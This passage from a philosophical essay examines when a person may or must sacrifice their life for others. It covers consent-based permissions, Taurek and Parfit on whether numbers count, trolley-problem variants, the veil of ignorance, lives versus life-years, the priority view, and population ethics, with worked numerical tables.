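Meacham has another objection that doesn't depend on demandingness. Suppose that working overtime would also take two units from your partner, who is happy to make the sacrifice for your child. You and your partner would each drop from 10 to 8, and the child would rise from 10 to 11. Other people would be worse off overall, so under Sider's rule you may not work overtime. But it is strange that your partner may not willingly give up two units for your child if you may.

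The rule can also require people to block each other's sacrifices. If a manager has to approve your overtime, the manager's own welfare isn't at stake, so the manager must do what is best in total and refuse. In the rescue case, if you can reach the old stranger only when a crew member lowers a boat, you may go, but the crew member may not lower it, since your 40 units are more than the stranger's 20. Meacham points out that almost every sacrifice needs somebody's cooperation, such as a shop assistant's or a bank clerk's. If everybody followed Sider's rule, hardly anyone could make the sacrifices it permits.

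Meacham concludes that you may disregard the losses of anyone who consents to the act, including yourself, and that the distinction between self and other isn't what matters. Gallant consents to missing the film when he stays at home, but not when Goofus tears up the ticket.

An act is permissible if it comes out best for some choice of how large a loss to ignore for each consenting person. A person's loss is the drop from the most welfare they could have had under any of the options. In the case of the old stranger, if you ignore your whole loss, dying counts as 40 + 20 = 60 units, against 40 for living, so you may die. If you ignore none of it, living comes out best, by 40 to 20, so you may live. The crew member may make the same choice on your behalf and lower the boat.

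The modest present is now permissible too. If we ignore losses of up to two units, the parent who works one week counts as having 10, which gives a total of 21. The parent who works two weeks has lost 2.1, which is over the limit, so that total stays at 19.8. The parent can decide how much to sacrifice, which Meacham thought Sider's rule had left out.

In the original rescue case, Meacham's view still requires you to die for two strangers who want to live. But if both sincerely tell you not to, you may ignore their losses as well as your own, and so may stay on the bank. Sider's rule gives no weight to what they say. This seems to favour Meacham's view, since most people would think that your duty changes if the strangers release you from it.

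Consent counts only if it is informed, competent and free from coercion, so it doesn't count if a person agrees to lose a hand because a dictator will otherwise kill him. Meacham leaves open whether a person must actually agree or whether it is enough that they would have agreed if they had understood. He thinks most of us are torn about a patient who refuses a blood transfusion only because he has never seen a needle.

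Slote had already considered consent and rejected it. First, he argues, killing someone who irrationally asks you to is more wrong than irrationally killing yourself, although both involve consent. Meacham replies that a person irrational enough for this to be true isn't competent, so his request doesn't count. Second, Slote argues, you may take a long pain yourself to spare someone else a short one, even if they object that this is silly. Meacham can allow this, because the loss you are ignoring is your own and you have agreed to it. The other person's objection would matter only if you wanted to ignore a loss of theirs.

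These replies are good, but it is less clear that consent gives other people as much freedom as it gives you. In a passage that Lange quotes, Portmore says that common sense forbids sacrificing one person's greater good for another's smaller good, even with the first person's permission. The boat case seems to count against this, because the crew member would only be helping you do what you have chosen. But if you asked the crew member to choose for you, or if the idea had come from the crew member, many people would expect some resistance, even if your consent was informed and competent. Meacham accepts that if a competent person really agreed to be left to drown, you could leave him, even if you could save him without giving anything up. He adds that it is very hard to imagine such a person in enough detail to be sure that he is competent.

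### Permission in both directions

Portmore describes a simple view that lets you put yourself first or last as you choose. It keeps one of Sider's two comparisons and changes the other. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better for others and better in total when your own welfare counts ten times, the weight that Scheffler suggested. You may refuse to die for up to ten strangers, and you may still die for one who has 20 years left. The parent may stop at one week of overtime, because the extra 0.1 now counts as 1 and outweighs the child's 0.9.

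Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert combined the permissions differently in *Permissions to Do Less Than the Best* (2012). As Hurka explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands, you have a duty to promote everyone's good, including your own. You also have a permission to pursue your own good and another not to pursue it. You may act on either permission only when it is strong enough to outweigh the duty, so there is a range of cases around the impartial verdict in which you may go either way.

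Under the entry's illustrative figures, you may choose one unit for yourself over as many as ten for a stranger, or one unit for a stranger over as many as two for yourself. In the rescue case you would lose 40 years, so either choice is allowed if others would gain between 20 and 400 years.

| Years that others gain if you die | Impartial view | Sider's rule | Portmore's combined rule | Hurka and Shubert's band |
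|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | You must live | Either | Either | You must live |
| From 20 to under 40 | You must live | Either | Either | Either |
| Over 40, up to 400 | You must die | You must die | Either | Either |
| Over 400 | You must die | You must die | You must die | You must die |

The band moves when the other person is close to you. If your duty to your child is five times as strong as your duty to a stranger, you may prefer one unit for yourself to at most two for your child, compared with ten for a stranger. You may also sacrifice more, perhaps three or four of your own units to give your child one. On these figures, you may die for your child if that would give the child at least ten more years, but you must die to save three of your children who each have 40 years left.

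Scheffler bases the permission to favour yourself on the personal point of view. As Slote observed, this can't explain why you may sacrifice your own greater good for a stranger, so a view that combines both permissions needs a different foundation. Ownership explains both more naturally.

However, if your life is yours to give away, it is not obvious why your permission to sacrifice it should have a limit. The limit on putting yourself first protects other people, who can complain if you let eleven of them drown, but putting yourself last leaves nobody else worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that common sense may condemn choosing a vastly smaller good for another. Dying to give a stranger one more day does seem a terrible mistake, but Sider would call it foolish rather than morally wrong.

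A limit also brings back the problem Sider began with. If your own good must always keep at least half its weight, it is wrong for Gallant to skip the film, because he gives up five units and nobody gains. He may give up his seat only to someone who would enjoy it at least half as much as he would.

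## Views that reject trading one life for several

Scheffler, Sider and Hurka let you choose an outcome without the largest total, but none of them doubts that two deaths are worse than one. John Taurek doubted this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), and thought that the number of strangers who would die can't by itself give you a duty to die for them. Other philosophers accept that five deaths are worse than one but deny that you may kill someone to prevent the five. Some of them also think that what you may do to another person depends on what you would have to do to yourself.

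### David's drug

Taurek imagined six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think that whoever has the drug should give it to the five, unless there is a special reason not to. Taurek disagreed, and in one of his arguments he supposed that the drug belongs to David.

If you told David that five deaths would be far worse than one, Taurek expected him to ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for him, and each stranger's death would be worse for that stranger. None of the five would expect David to die for him alone, and Taurek thought it absurd that they could strengthen their claim by adding their happiness together. In his view, David wrongs nobody by taking his own drug, but the others would be murderers if they attacked him and took it.

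Taurek then considered a third party who owns the drug and owes the five nothing. If David may choose the outcome that is best for himself, Taurek saw no reason why this person may not choose it too. He concluded that nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them. For someone who cares about all six equally, he suggested tossing a coin, which gives each of them an even chance. He would still toss it if there were fifty people on the other side, although this would save 25.5 people on average and giving the drug to the fifty would save fifty for certain.

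Taurek thought that people who count lives are treating them like valuable objects. If you could save either five equally precious objects or one from a fire, you would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to you. But on his view, a person's death matters to you because of what that person loses, and nobody loses five lives. Similarly, he argued that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

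In the rescue case, Taurek would let you refuse to die however many strangers there were. A multiplier of 10 no longer lets you refuse once there are eleven strangers, but on his view the eleventh adds nothing to the reason you had to die for the first. You could still have to save the child in the pond, because the child would lose 40 years and you would lose one day. Taurek agreed that one person's loss can be so much greater than another's that the second person should accept theirs, but he set that point very high. He didn't think that anyone should give up an arm to save someone else's life.

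This view allows you to die for the strangers, but you would have no more reason to do it for fifty than for one. That is hard to believe, because someone deciding whether to swim out to a sinking boat would surely want to know how many people were on board.

### Why the permission may be David's alone

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit pointed out that Taurek needs the permission to be one that anybody could use on David's behalf. Most of us think it is agent-relative. David may save *himself*, but a stranger who gives David the drug is not saving himself. The stranger would lose nothing by helping the five, so he lacks David's excuse for letting them die.

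Parfit's own example was a choice between one stranger's arm and another's life, but the same conflict arises over the drug. These three claims can't all be true:

- David may save himself rather than the five.
- A stranger who owns the drug, and has nothing to lose, ought to save the five.
- Whether someone ought to save the five can't depend on whether he would lose his own life by doing so.

Taurek gave up the second claim. Godwin gave up the first, since he thought the valet should choose to die because an impartial judge would choose it. Most people would give up the third. Parfit thought that was the right one to give up, since Taurek had neither defended it nor mentioned agent-relative permissions.

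Taurek offered something like a defence when he asked why one person may not take the same interest in another's welfare as that person does. Parfit answered that if you cared about David as much as David does, you would love him deeply, and perhaps you may save someone you love. But it doesn't follow that you may give a stranger the same priority. Taurek had to accept that a passer-by could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Far fewer people will believe this than will believe that David may keep his drug.

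Parfit also thought that losses can be added up. Someone who has fifty minor headaches may suffer more in total than someone who has one migraine. If we understand that total when one person has all the headaches, we can understand it when fifty people have one each. Nobody feels all the suffering of the fifty people, but a person who has fifty headaches never feels all of theirs at once either.

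Taurek argued that a decent person prefers the better outcome, so if five deaths were worse than one, David would be at fault for preferring the five deaths. Parfit replied that you may prefer the worse outcome when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from you. The agent-favouring permission rests on this idea, which lets David keep the drug without denying that the numbers matter.

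Parfit had some sympathy for tossing a coin, since it gives David a chance he wouldn't otherwise have. But he thought the five lives outweigh that chance, and that leaving more to luck doesn't get rid of bad luck. He also denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern for people: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Taurek admitted in a footnote that overlapping groups caused him trouble. Suppose you can save Ann, both Ann and Ben, or Carl. You would toss a coin between Ann and Carl. You would clearly rather save Ann and Ben than Ann alone, since nobody loses by it. But Taurek also tells you to toss a coin between Carl and the pair, so adding Ben matters when the alternative is saving Ann alone but not when it is saving Carl. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

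If Parfit is right, a passing yachtsman who can reach either you or the two strangers must save them and let you drown, even though you would have been allowed to save yourself instead. Parfit did not say how many strangers you may let die to save yourself, only that the priority we may give ourselves is not absolute, and that you must save a stranger's life rather than your own umbrella.

### The trolley problem

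The yachtsman would let you drown but wouldn't kill you, whereas the trolley problem is about when you may kill one person to save several.

*Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces the history of the trolley problem. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer onto a track where five men are working or onto one where there is a single man. She thought it obvious that he should steer towards the single man. Yet it seems wrong to kill a healthy person and use his body to save several patients. Foot's explanation was that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas a doctor who leaves the healthy person alone kills nobody.

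The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If he does nothing, he lets five people die, and if he throws the switch, he kills one. Most people think he may throw it, although by Foot's reasoning he may not. Thomson also imagined someone on a footbridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man into its path. Most people say he may not push the man.

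A consequentialist who looks only at welfare sees no moral difference between these cases. If everyone has 40 years left, killing one person to save five adds 160 years to the total each time. Someone who honours life by never killing would refuse in all of them. People who would kill in some cases but not others have to explain the difference. In a 1976 version, where a passenger can turn the trolley after the driver has died, Thomson suggested that the passenger does something to the trolley, while the person on the bridge does something to the man. She introduced the bystander in 1985 and held that he may throw the switch, but in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she concluded that he may not.

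### If you would not die, you may not kill

In her new argument, the bystander has a third option. He can let the trolley run on and kill the five, turn it right and kill one workman, or turn it left and kill himself.

| What the bystander does | Bystander | Workman | The five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Turns the trolley onto the workman | 40 | 0 | 200 | 240 |
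| Turns it onto himself | 0 | 40 | 200 | 240 |

On the impartial view, the bystander must turn the trolley, either onto himself or onto the workman. Scheffler's multiplier allows him to refuse to die, but unless we add a constraint on killing, he must then turn the trolley onto the workman, since that saves the five without any loss to himself. Thomson reached almost the opposite verdict, that he may turn the trolley onto himself or do nothing, but may not kill the workman.

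Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs her reasoning, which goes roughly like this when you are the bystander:

1. If you could save the five by killing either yourself or the workman, you may not kill the workman.
2. You don't have to kill yourself to save the five.
3. So if you aren't willing to die, you must let the five die.
4. Now suppose that you no longer have the option of dying. If you would have refused it anyway, you can't decently make the workman pay a price that you would not pay.
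5. If you would have accepted it, the workman still hasn't agreed to die, and he has no duty to be as generous as you are.
6. So in either case, you may not turn the trolley onto him.

Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, quotes Thomson's defence of the first step. She asks, if the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself, "how dare he throw the switch to the right"? She thought the fourth step would apply to nearly everyone, because very few of us would really choose to die.

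Shaver's main objection is to that fourth step, because a flawed character doesn't make the right act wrong. Suppose you are so selfish that you wouldn't put up with a blackened toenail to save five people. You might then be in no position to blacken somebody else's, but you still should, since the five will otherwise die. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be embarrassed to bring in conscription, but whether he ought to depends on whether the country needs soldiers. Shaver adds that a bystander who feels disqualified could hand the decision to someone who would have been willing to die.

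Thomson could reply that a selfish person has a duty to put up with a blackened toenail, but nobody has a duty to die for five strangers. Perhaps you may impose a loss on someone only if you would have had a duty to bear it yourself. This is a better principle than one about willingness. Shaver answers that we are more confident that the bystander may throw the switch than we are of the principle. He also asks why you have no duty to die. If it is because you may give your own interests extra weight, that is no reason to forbid you to sacrifice the workman. Parfit replies to Taurek in much the same way, arguing that a permission to save yourself doesn't settle what you may do when somebody else's life is at stake.

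Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives several examples in which you may impose a loss on someone else that you wouldn't have to accept voluntarily yourself. You may give evidence that sends a man to prison, although you needn't testify against yourself. You may drive a competitor out of business to raise money for a cause, but you needn't close your own business for it. If you are drowning, you may keep your life preserver even if it could save five other people. But if you are safe and have one to spare, you may give it to the five rather than to one person who also needs it.

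Thomson would say that in the life preserver example you only let the one person die. Kamm agrees that this matters, but then Thomson's argument has to rest on the ban on killing, not on the fact that you wouldn't have given up your own life. Kamm's shield example is closer to the trolley case. She thinks you may put a shield around the five even if you know that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, and even if you wouldn't have used it had the trolley been about to bounce towards you. This example is less decisive, since anyone Thomson has persuaded about the switch may also have doubts about the shield.

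Kamm also questions whether we can draw conclusions about a choice between two options from a case with three. You may not kill a murderer to stop him if you could shoot him in the leg, but you may if killing him is the only way. A natural reply is that you would shoot him in the leg if you could, whereas most bystanders would refuse to sacrifice themselves even if they had that option. Kamm answers that an option can matter even if you won't take it. When the choice is between your own life and the workman's, you might have to treat the two alike, perhaps by tossing a coin. You would have no such duty if your own life were never at risk.

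That leaves the fifth step, which concerns consent. Shaver notes that if the workman's refusal settles the matter, the story about turning the trolley onto yourself was unnecessary. And if objections count, the five people haven't agreed to die either. Fischer, in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, gives a more sympathetic version of Thomson's central idea, that nobody may force you, in the name of morality, to do more than your duty. But Kamm distinguishes between imposing a loss on the workman and demanding that he be generous. She thinks he may resist, even by sending the trolley back. So the bystander could be permitted to kill the workman even though the workman has no duty to let it happen.

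These replies seem to me to defeat Thomson's argument. It may still be wrong to throw the switch, because it may be wrong to kill an innocent person even to save five. But the fact that you needn't die for the five doesn't show this.

### When the person who would kill must die

Thomson did think that one person has to die in the case of a driver whose brakes fail as he heads towards five people. He can keep going, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he can't say that he merely let the five die. Kamm reports that Thomson thought this driver had a duty to kill himself, because he would otherwise be killing five people unjustly.

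In the rescue case you didn't endanger the strangers. Suppose instead that you are in a speedboat with jammed controls, heading for two swimmers, and can avoid them only by steering into rocks that will kill you. Thomson's reasoning requires you to hit the rocks. If there is only one swimmer, the impartial view lets you do either, since 40 years of life will be lost either way, but a strict ban on killing still requires you to hit the rocks. So a moral view that never requires you to die to rescue others can be more demanding than the impartial view when you are the one endangering them.

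Kamm doubts that the difference between the driver and the bystander explains as much as Thomson hoped. The driver would kill five people if he did nothing, but he is still not permitted to press a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. If so, it matters how you kill the one person as well as whether you would otherwise have killed the five.

### If you would push, must you jump?

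Peter Unger had already used a case with three options to argue for self-sacrifice in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*. As Kamm describes it, a trolley is heading for six people, and a bystander can turn it towards three others or towards one. Unger thought that the bystander may turn it towards the three, but that if he would do so, he should turn it towards the one instead, even if he is the one. Kamm reports that Unger appealed to a Principle of Ethical Integrity, under which anyone prepared to impose a loss on other people must be prepared to take it on themselves.

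Unger and Thomson both connected what you may do to another person with what you must do to yourself. Thomson was sure that you needn't die, and inferred that you may not kill the workman. Unger was sure that you may turn the trolley onto other people, and inferred that you must be ready to turn it onto yourself. Kamm rejects the connection, so she can say that you may turn the trolley onto someone else but needn't turn it onto yourself.

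Unger's principle could apply well beyond trolley cases. Most people think that a yachtsman should leave one swimmer to drown if he can save two others instead. If he must be willing to do to himself whatever he would do to that swimmer, he would have to die to save two strangers. But a weaker form of integrity may be enough. Kamm says that if you may turn the trolley onto somebody else, you must accept that somebody else may turn it onto you. The yachtsman could consistently leave one swimmer to save two, accept that others may leave him to save two, and still refuse to jump in and die.

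*The Unselfish Trolley Problem*, a post by elharo on the discussion site LessWrong, compares two cases. In the first, you are on a footbridge beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley if you push him. In the second, you are alone on the bridge and only your own body could stop it. The post asks whether a duty to push the man would also mean a duty to jump, and suggests that jumping is, if anything, the better act.

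Whether you must also jump depends on why you think you should push the man off the bridge. If your reason is that pushing would save a net 160 years of life, you must also jump, because jumping saves exactly as many. If you think only that you may push, it follows at most that you may jump. If you think people may give their own lives extra weight, you can consistently believe that you must push but needn't jump, since you lose almost nothing by pushing. One commenter said something like this: he would push, but he cared more about his own life than about five strangers. His position is consistent but unattractive, because the man on the bridge presumably cares about his own life just as much, and the commenter would give him no say.

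The post illustrates this with a person beside you who is too light to stop the trolley but strong enough to push you in front of it. Anyone who thinks it is right to push a stranger has to accept that this person would be right to push you. This is Kamm's weaker requirement again, and it may make some people uncomfortable enough to change their minds about pushing.

In another version, the trolley is heading for you, and you can send it towards five people who were safe. If you do, you live and they die, just as when you refuse to turn a trolley from the five onto yourself. On the impartial view, the two choices are equally wrong. But if killing is worse than letting die, sending the trolley towards the five is much worse. As Kagan objected to Scheffler, giving your own interests extra weight can't explain this difference.

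### Choosing before you know who you are

The post's own answer comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Suppose everyone on the bridge and the track must agree on a rule before learning who they will be, and each has an equal chance of being anyone.

When there is someone to push, seven people are involved. If the rule is to push, one of them dies, so each has a 6 in 7 chance of living. If the rule is not to push, the five on the track die, so each has a 2 in 7 chance. When you are alone on the bridge, six people are involved. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of living if the rule is to jump, and a 1 in 6 chance if it is not to jump. Even someone who cared only about himself would choose the rule of pushing in the first case and the rule of jumping in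 the second.

| Case | People involved | Chance of living if one person dies for the others | Chance if nobody does | Expected years for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 7 | 6 in 7 | 2 in 7 | 34.3 or 11.4 |
| Jumping yourself | 6 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 33.3 or 6.7 |
| Rescue case, two strangers | 3 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 26.7 or 13.3 |
| Rescue case, one stranger | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 20 or 20 |

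These verdicts match the impartial view because, if you are equally likely to be any of the people involved, your expected years are the total divided by the number of people. As long as the same people are involved whatever you do, the rule with the largest total also gives each of them the best prospects.

Rawls himself didn't reason quite this way. He thought that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible. On the bridge, the worst position is dying now, and somebody will be in it whichever rule they choose, so that principle alone doesn't tell them to push or to jump. To reach the post's answer, we must also assume that they would choose the rule that gives them the best chance of surviving.

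If we accept that assumption, the veil also supports killing a healthy person for his organs. With five patients and one donor, a rule of operating gives each of the six a 5 in 6 chance of survival, and a rule of leaving the donor alone gives each a 1 in 6 chance, as in the jumping case. Anyone who thinks the operation would be wrong even if it didn't damage people's trust in hospitals must believe that something besides people's chances of survival matters. They may then doubt that those chances determine whether you should jump.

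Suppose, though, that everyone on the bridge and the track would have agreed to the rule, and you now find that you are the one on the bridge. You never actually agreed to it, and the fact that you would have agreed is not a promise. You also no longer have the reason you would have had for agreeing, which was to improve your own chances. When you didn't know who you were, not jumping would have given you a 1 in 6 chance of living, but now it makes you certain to live. Similarly, it would have been sensible to insure your house last year, but if you didn't and it never burned down, you don't now owe the premium to people whose houses did.

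A defender can say that the veil was meant as a way of being fair, not as a contract, because it stops you from favouring a rule just because it suits you. But it does this by hiding which life is yours, and many people think that the fact that a life is yours is what permits you to refuse to give it up. Taurek's David could say that he never had an equal chance of being each of the six, because he has always been David and the drug has always been his.

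In the post's dice game, you are between ignorance and knowledge. A kidnapper will roll a die. On a six, you go free and five other people die. Otherwise, all six of you die. But if you agree to die without a roll, the other five go free. By agreeing, you give up a 1 in 6 chance of another 40 years, or 6.7 expected years, and the others gain 200 years in total, which is 30 times as much. If he rolls two dice and you go free only on a double six, they gain 180 times as much as you give up. With three dice, they gain 1,080 times as much.

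If your multiplier is 10, you must agree even when there is only one die. If it is 240, which would let you keep $10,000 rather than save a stranger's life, you may refuse with one die or two but not with three. So someone who defends the permission to refuse can hold that it survives some uncertainty about your place. The better your chance of living, the more you lose by agreeing, and the more the people you could save must stand to gain before you have to agree.

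An agreement that people actually made is different. Taurek thought that if the five had contracted with you for the drug, you would have to give it to them even though you would rather save your friend. Parfit accepted that people may have to fulfil contracts and military duties even when this requires a heavy sacrifice. Six sailors might agree before a voyage that, if the lifeboat can hold only five, they will draw lots and the loser will go over the side. The loser would then have a reason to go that the stranger on the bridge doesn't have, because he gave his word and the others risked their lives on the same terms.

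## Whose welfare counts and how it is added up

Everyone in the rescue case has 40 good years ahead, so it makes no difference whether you count the people you save or the years they gain. The choice matters in most real rescues, because rescuers are rarely the same age as the people they save. On the impartial view, your own welfare has the same weight as anyone else's. But that leaves open how to compare one long life with two short ones, whether to count people who haven't been born, and how much a year of a pig's life counts compared with a year of yours, so two people who accept the view can disagree about whether you must die.

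### Lives or years

Suppose you have 60 years left to live, and you can save two drowning strangers, who have ten years left each, only by dying yourself. If you count lives, you must save them, because two people will then survive instead of one. But saving them would be wrong if you count years, because the strangers would gain 20 years between them and you would lose 60.

In 1987 the philosopher John Harris argued that we should save as many lives as we can, not as many years of life. He was attacking the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a unit that health services use to compare treatments, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as less. His argument echoed Parfit's reply to Taurek, that each person counts for one and so more people count for more. He thought that a state which favours patients with longer or healthier futures treats the others as worth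 less, and he compared this to racial discrimination.

Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, answers that saving a life always means postponing a death, as Harris admitted, and that some postponements are longer than others. Chappell imagines a drug that could give Alice another 20 years or give Brian and Cody five years each. He would give it to Alice. The drug would do more for her, and choosing her doesn't imply that she matters more than Brian. He borrows an example from Ronald Dworkin, in which a parent has one dose of medicine and two children, one dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would not show equal concern for them.

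Harris was worried about a state that ranks its citizens, and a rescuer is not a state. But on the impartial view, you must judge your own case as a fair official would, so his argument would apply to you if it were sound. Counting lives would then, awkwardly, require you to give up 60 years to save the two strangers even if they had only a week left each.

Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein think we should value both the number of people we save and the years they gain. On a view like theirs, each person saved might be worth a fixed bonus on top of their years. You would then have to die for the two strangers only if the bonus were more than 40 years per person, because overall your death would save one more person but lose 40 years of life.

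Chappell rejects any such bonus, but he admits that most people would rather give five more years to each of six patients than six more years to each of five, though both total 30 years. He suggests that five years is long enough to do something that matters to you, such as seeing a child grow up, and that a sixth year adds little. If so, people are not responding to the number of patients. Giving one year to each of 30 patients seems less worthwhile than giving five years to six, and giving one extra second to each of a billion people seems pointless, although those seconds total a little over 30 years.

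For the same reason, a year may be worth more at some ages than at others. Chappell thinks the years between late adolescence and early retirement usually matter most, because people raise families and build careers in them, though he considers this an empirical question. If you are 30 with 50 years left, and you could die to save a newborn who would live for 80, counting years requires you to do it. But on Jeff McMahan's account, death harms a baby less because it has so little psychological connection to its future, so you might be right to live.

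Adjusting for quality of life makes the impartial view harsher. Suppose an illness halves the value of each of your remaining 40 years. You would lose 20 units by dying, while a healthy stranger with 40 years left would lose 40, so the view requires you to die to save that one person. Harris complained that using QALYs penalises people twice, because they already have a disability and are then given a lower claim to treatment. Chappell replies that the method favours whoever would gain most, which is sometimes the sicker patient, and that the unfairness lies in the illness. This is a fair defence of how a hospital spends its budget, but it is harder to accept as a reason why a sick person must die for a healthy one.

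Members of the public lean towards counting years of life. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* reports a global survey in which around two-thirds of respondents chose to give a vaccine to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left rather than to a 75-year-old with about ten.

### Priority to the worse off

You have lived 60 good years and have 20 left. A child of ten will die unless you give your life, but would live another 15 years if you did. You would lose more than the child would gain, so on the impartial view it would be wrong to sacrifice yourself. Many people would still think the child has the stronger claim, because you have already had so many more years.

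Parfit discussed a similar case from Thomas Nagel, a choice between giving a larger benefit to one child and helping another who is worse off. For a utilitarian, only the size of the benefits matters. On what Parfit called the priority view, a benefit also matters more the worse off the recipient is. You can express this by adding up the square root of each person's lifetime welfare, or another function of it that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases.

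If you live, your lifetime total rises from 60 to 80, and its square root rises by √80 − √60, or about 1.20. If the child lives, the child's total rises from 10 to 25, and its square root rises by √25 − √10, or about 1.84. The child's 15 years therefore count for more than your 20, so by this measure you must die. You would have to die even if the child gained only a little over nine years.

The priority view can also excuse you from a sacrifice, because it doesn't always favour the people you could save.

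| Who is involved | Years you would lose | Years others would gain | Your loss by square roots | Others' gain by square roots | On the impartial view | On the priority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have lived 60 years; one child has lived 10 | 20 | 15 | 1.20 | 1.84 | Dying is wrong | You must die |
| You have lived 20 years; two strangers have lived 60 each | 40 | 50 | 3.27 | 2.95 | You must die | Dying is wrong |

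The result depends on how good the past years were, not how many there were. If your first 60 years had been so hard that they were worth only 15 units, your remaining 20 good years would count for 2.04, more than the child's 1.84, so you should live.

Some philosophers favour the child because they think inequality itself is bad, but this has a strange consequence for self-sacrifice. Suppose nobody can save the child. If you die now at 60 instead of living to 80, your life will be 50 years longer than the child's instead of 70. These philosophers must agree that your death would be better in one way, though nobody would gain from it. This is known as the levelling down objection. The priority view avoids it, because your death would not benefit anyone who is badly off.

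One reply is that inequality is bad *for* the people who have less, so they would gain something from levelling down. Parfit answered in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it could not have been bad for people in Europe that people in America, whom they had never heard of, were better off.

The priority view has its own difficulties. It does not require square roots, and if we use logarithms instead, you have to die once the child would gain about three years and four months. The view can also seem wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose a doctor can give the ten-year-old either 15 more years for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 32 more. The gamble gives 16 more years on average, but the average square root of the child's lifespan is 4.82, against 5 for the certain treatment, so the view requires the doctor to choose the treatment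 that does the child less good on average. A defender can call this reasonable caution, but caution is a different idea from helping people who are worse off.

It is also unclear whether the argument is about old people or young ones. Davies, in *Healthcare Priorities*, points out that discussions of age often fail to distinguish the claim that the old should have low priority from the claim that the young should have high priority. If you are 75 and the person drowning is 50, only the first claim gives you an extra reason to die. Harris, despite insisting on counting lives, held something like the first claim. According to Chappell, he gave all non-elderly people the same degree of priority over the elderly.

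### If only suffering counts

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. On the simplest version of this view, only the amount of suffering matters. The 40 good years ahead of each stranger then add nothing to the value of saving them, and a painless death is no loss in itself.

If morality requires minimising suffering, whether you should die to save others depends on how much suffering each outcome contains. Suppose drowning is as bad as a week of suffering, and everyone who survives will suffer for a year in total over the rest of their life, including when they eventually die. If you drown to save two strangers, the total is two years and a week. If you let them drown, it is one year and two weeks. So you must let them drown, and the more strangers there are, the stronger the reason. You should save them only if drowning involves more suffering than the rest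 of a survivor's life. All three of you drowning would produce the least suffering, three weeks.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in 2013 that a view concerned only with suffering would prefer a healthcare system that saved as few lives as possible. In *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, Ajantaival (2023) defends such views against the charge that they recommend absurd acts, partly by arguing that saving lives matters because of its effects on other people. A society that protects its members can cooperate to prevent the worst suffering, while letting them die or killing them invites conflict and fear.

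In practice this reply can reverse the verdict. Suppose each person spares others two years of suffering over the rest of their life. Each survivor then reduces total suffering by a net year, and you must die for two strangers, as on the impartial view. But the rescue case assumes that nobody else is affected, so the reply doesn't apply there. It also makes a stranger's claim to rescue depend on how useful they are. An isolated old man who enjoys his life but helps nobody would have no claim.

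Ajantaival offers two other replies. One is to judge acts by something besides their results, since a person of good character would not walk past drowning children whatever the calculation. The other is to count more things as bad for people, including dying early, failing in what they set out to do and not getting what they want. If an early death is bad in itself, two early deaths are worse than one, and you must again die for two strangers who want to live. This second reply seems to me the best of his replies because it explains why the death is bad for the stranger, but it gives up the idea that only suffering counts.

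### People who do not exist yet

Utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise the total welfare of everyone who ever lives or their average welfare. The choice makes no difference in the rescue case, because the same people exist whatever you do, so the average is the total divided by a fixed number.

They can disagree when your sacrifice would bring new people into being. Suppose you live on an island with a hundred others who can no longer have children. You can fetch a medicine that will let three more people be born, but the journey will kill you. Everyone on the island, including you if you stay, will have a lifetime welfare of 80 units, as would the three new people. You have had 40 of your 80 so far. Leave aside how the islanders feel about having children, and assume that nobody else exists.

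| View | What the new people add | What you lose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 | 40 | You must go |
| Average | The average falls from 80 to 79.6 | Included in the average | Going is wrong |
| Critical level of 70 units | 30 | 40 | Going is wrong |
| Existing people only | Nothing | 40 | Going is wrong |

On the total view, the new lives don't have to be nearly this good. You would also have to die so that 81 people could each have a life worth half a unit. This view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit found repugnant and called the Repugnant Conclusion.

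The average view avoids that result, but it makes your duty depend on people who have nothing to do with the choice. If the hundred islanders had lives worth only 20 units each, your journey would raise the average from 20.6 to 21.9, and you would have to go. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) describes another problem, the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose you stay on the island and the only question is whom to add to it. Adding one person with a miserable life worth −10 would reduce the average to 79.1, while adding three people with good lives worth 40 each would reduce it to 78.8. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the miserable person.

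The critical-level view in the table subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding them up. At 70 units, each new islander adds only ten. A lower level would require you to go, and the right level is hard to determine. Dusel and Wieck note that this view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

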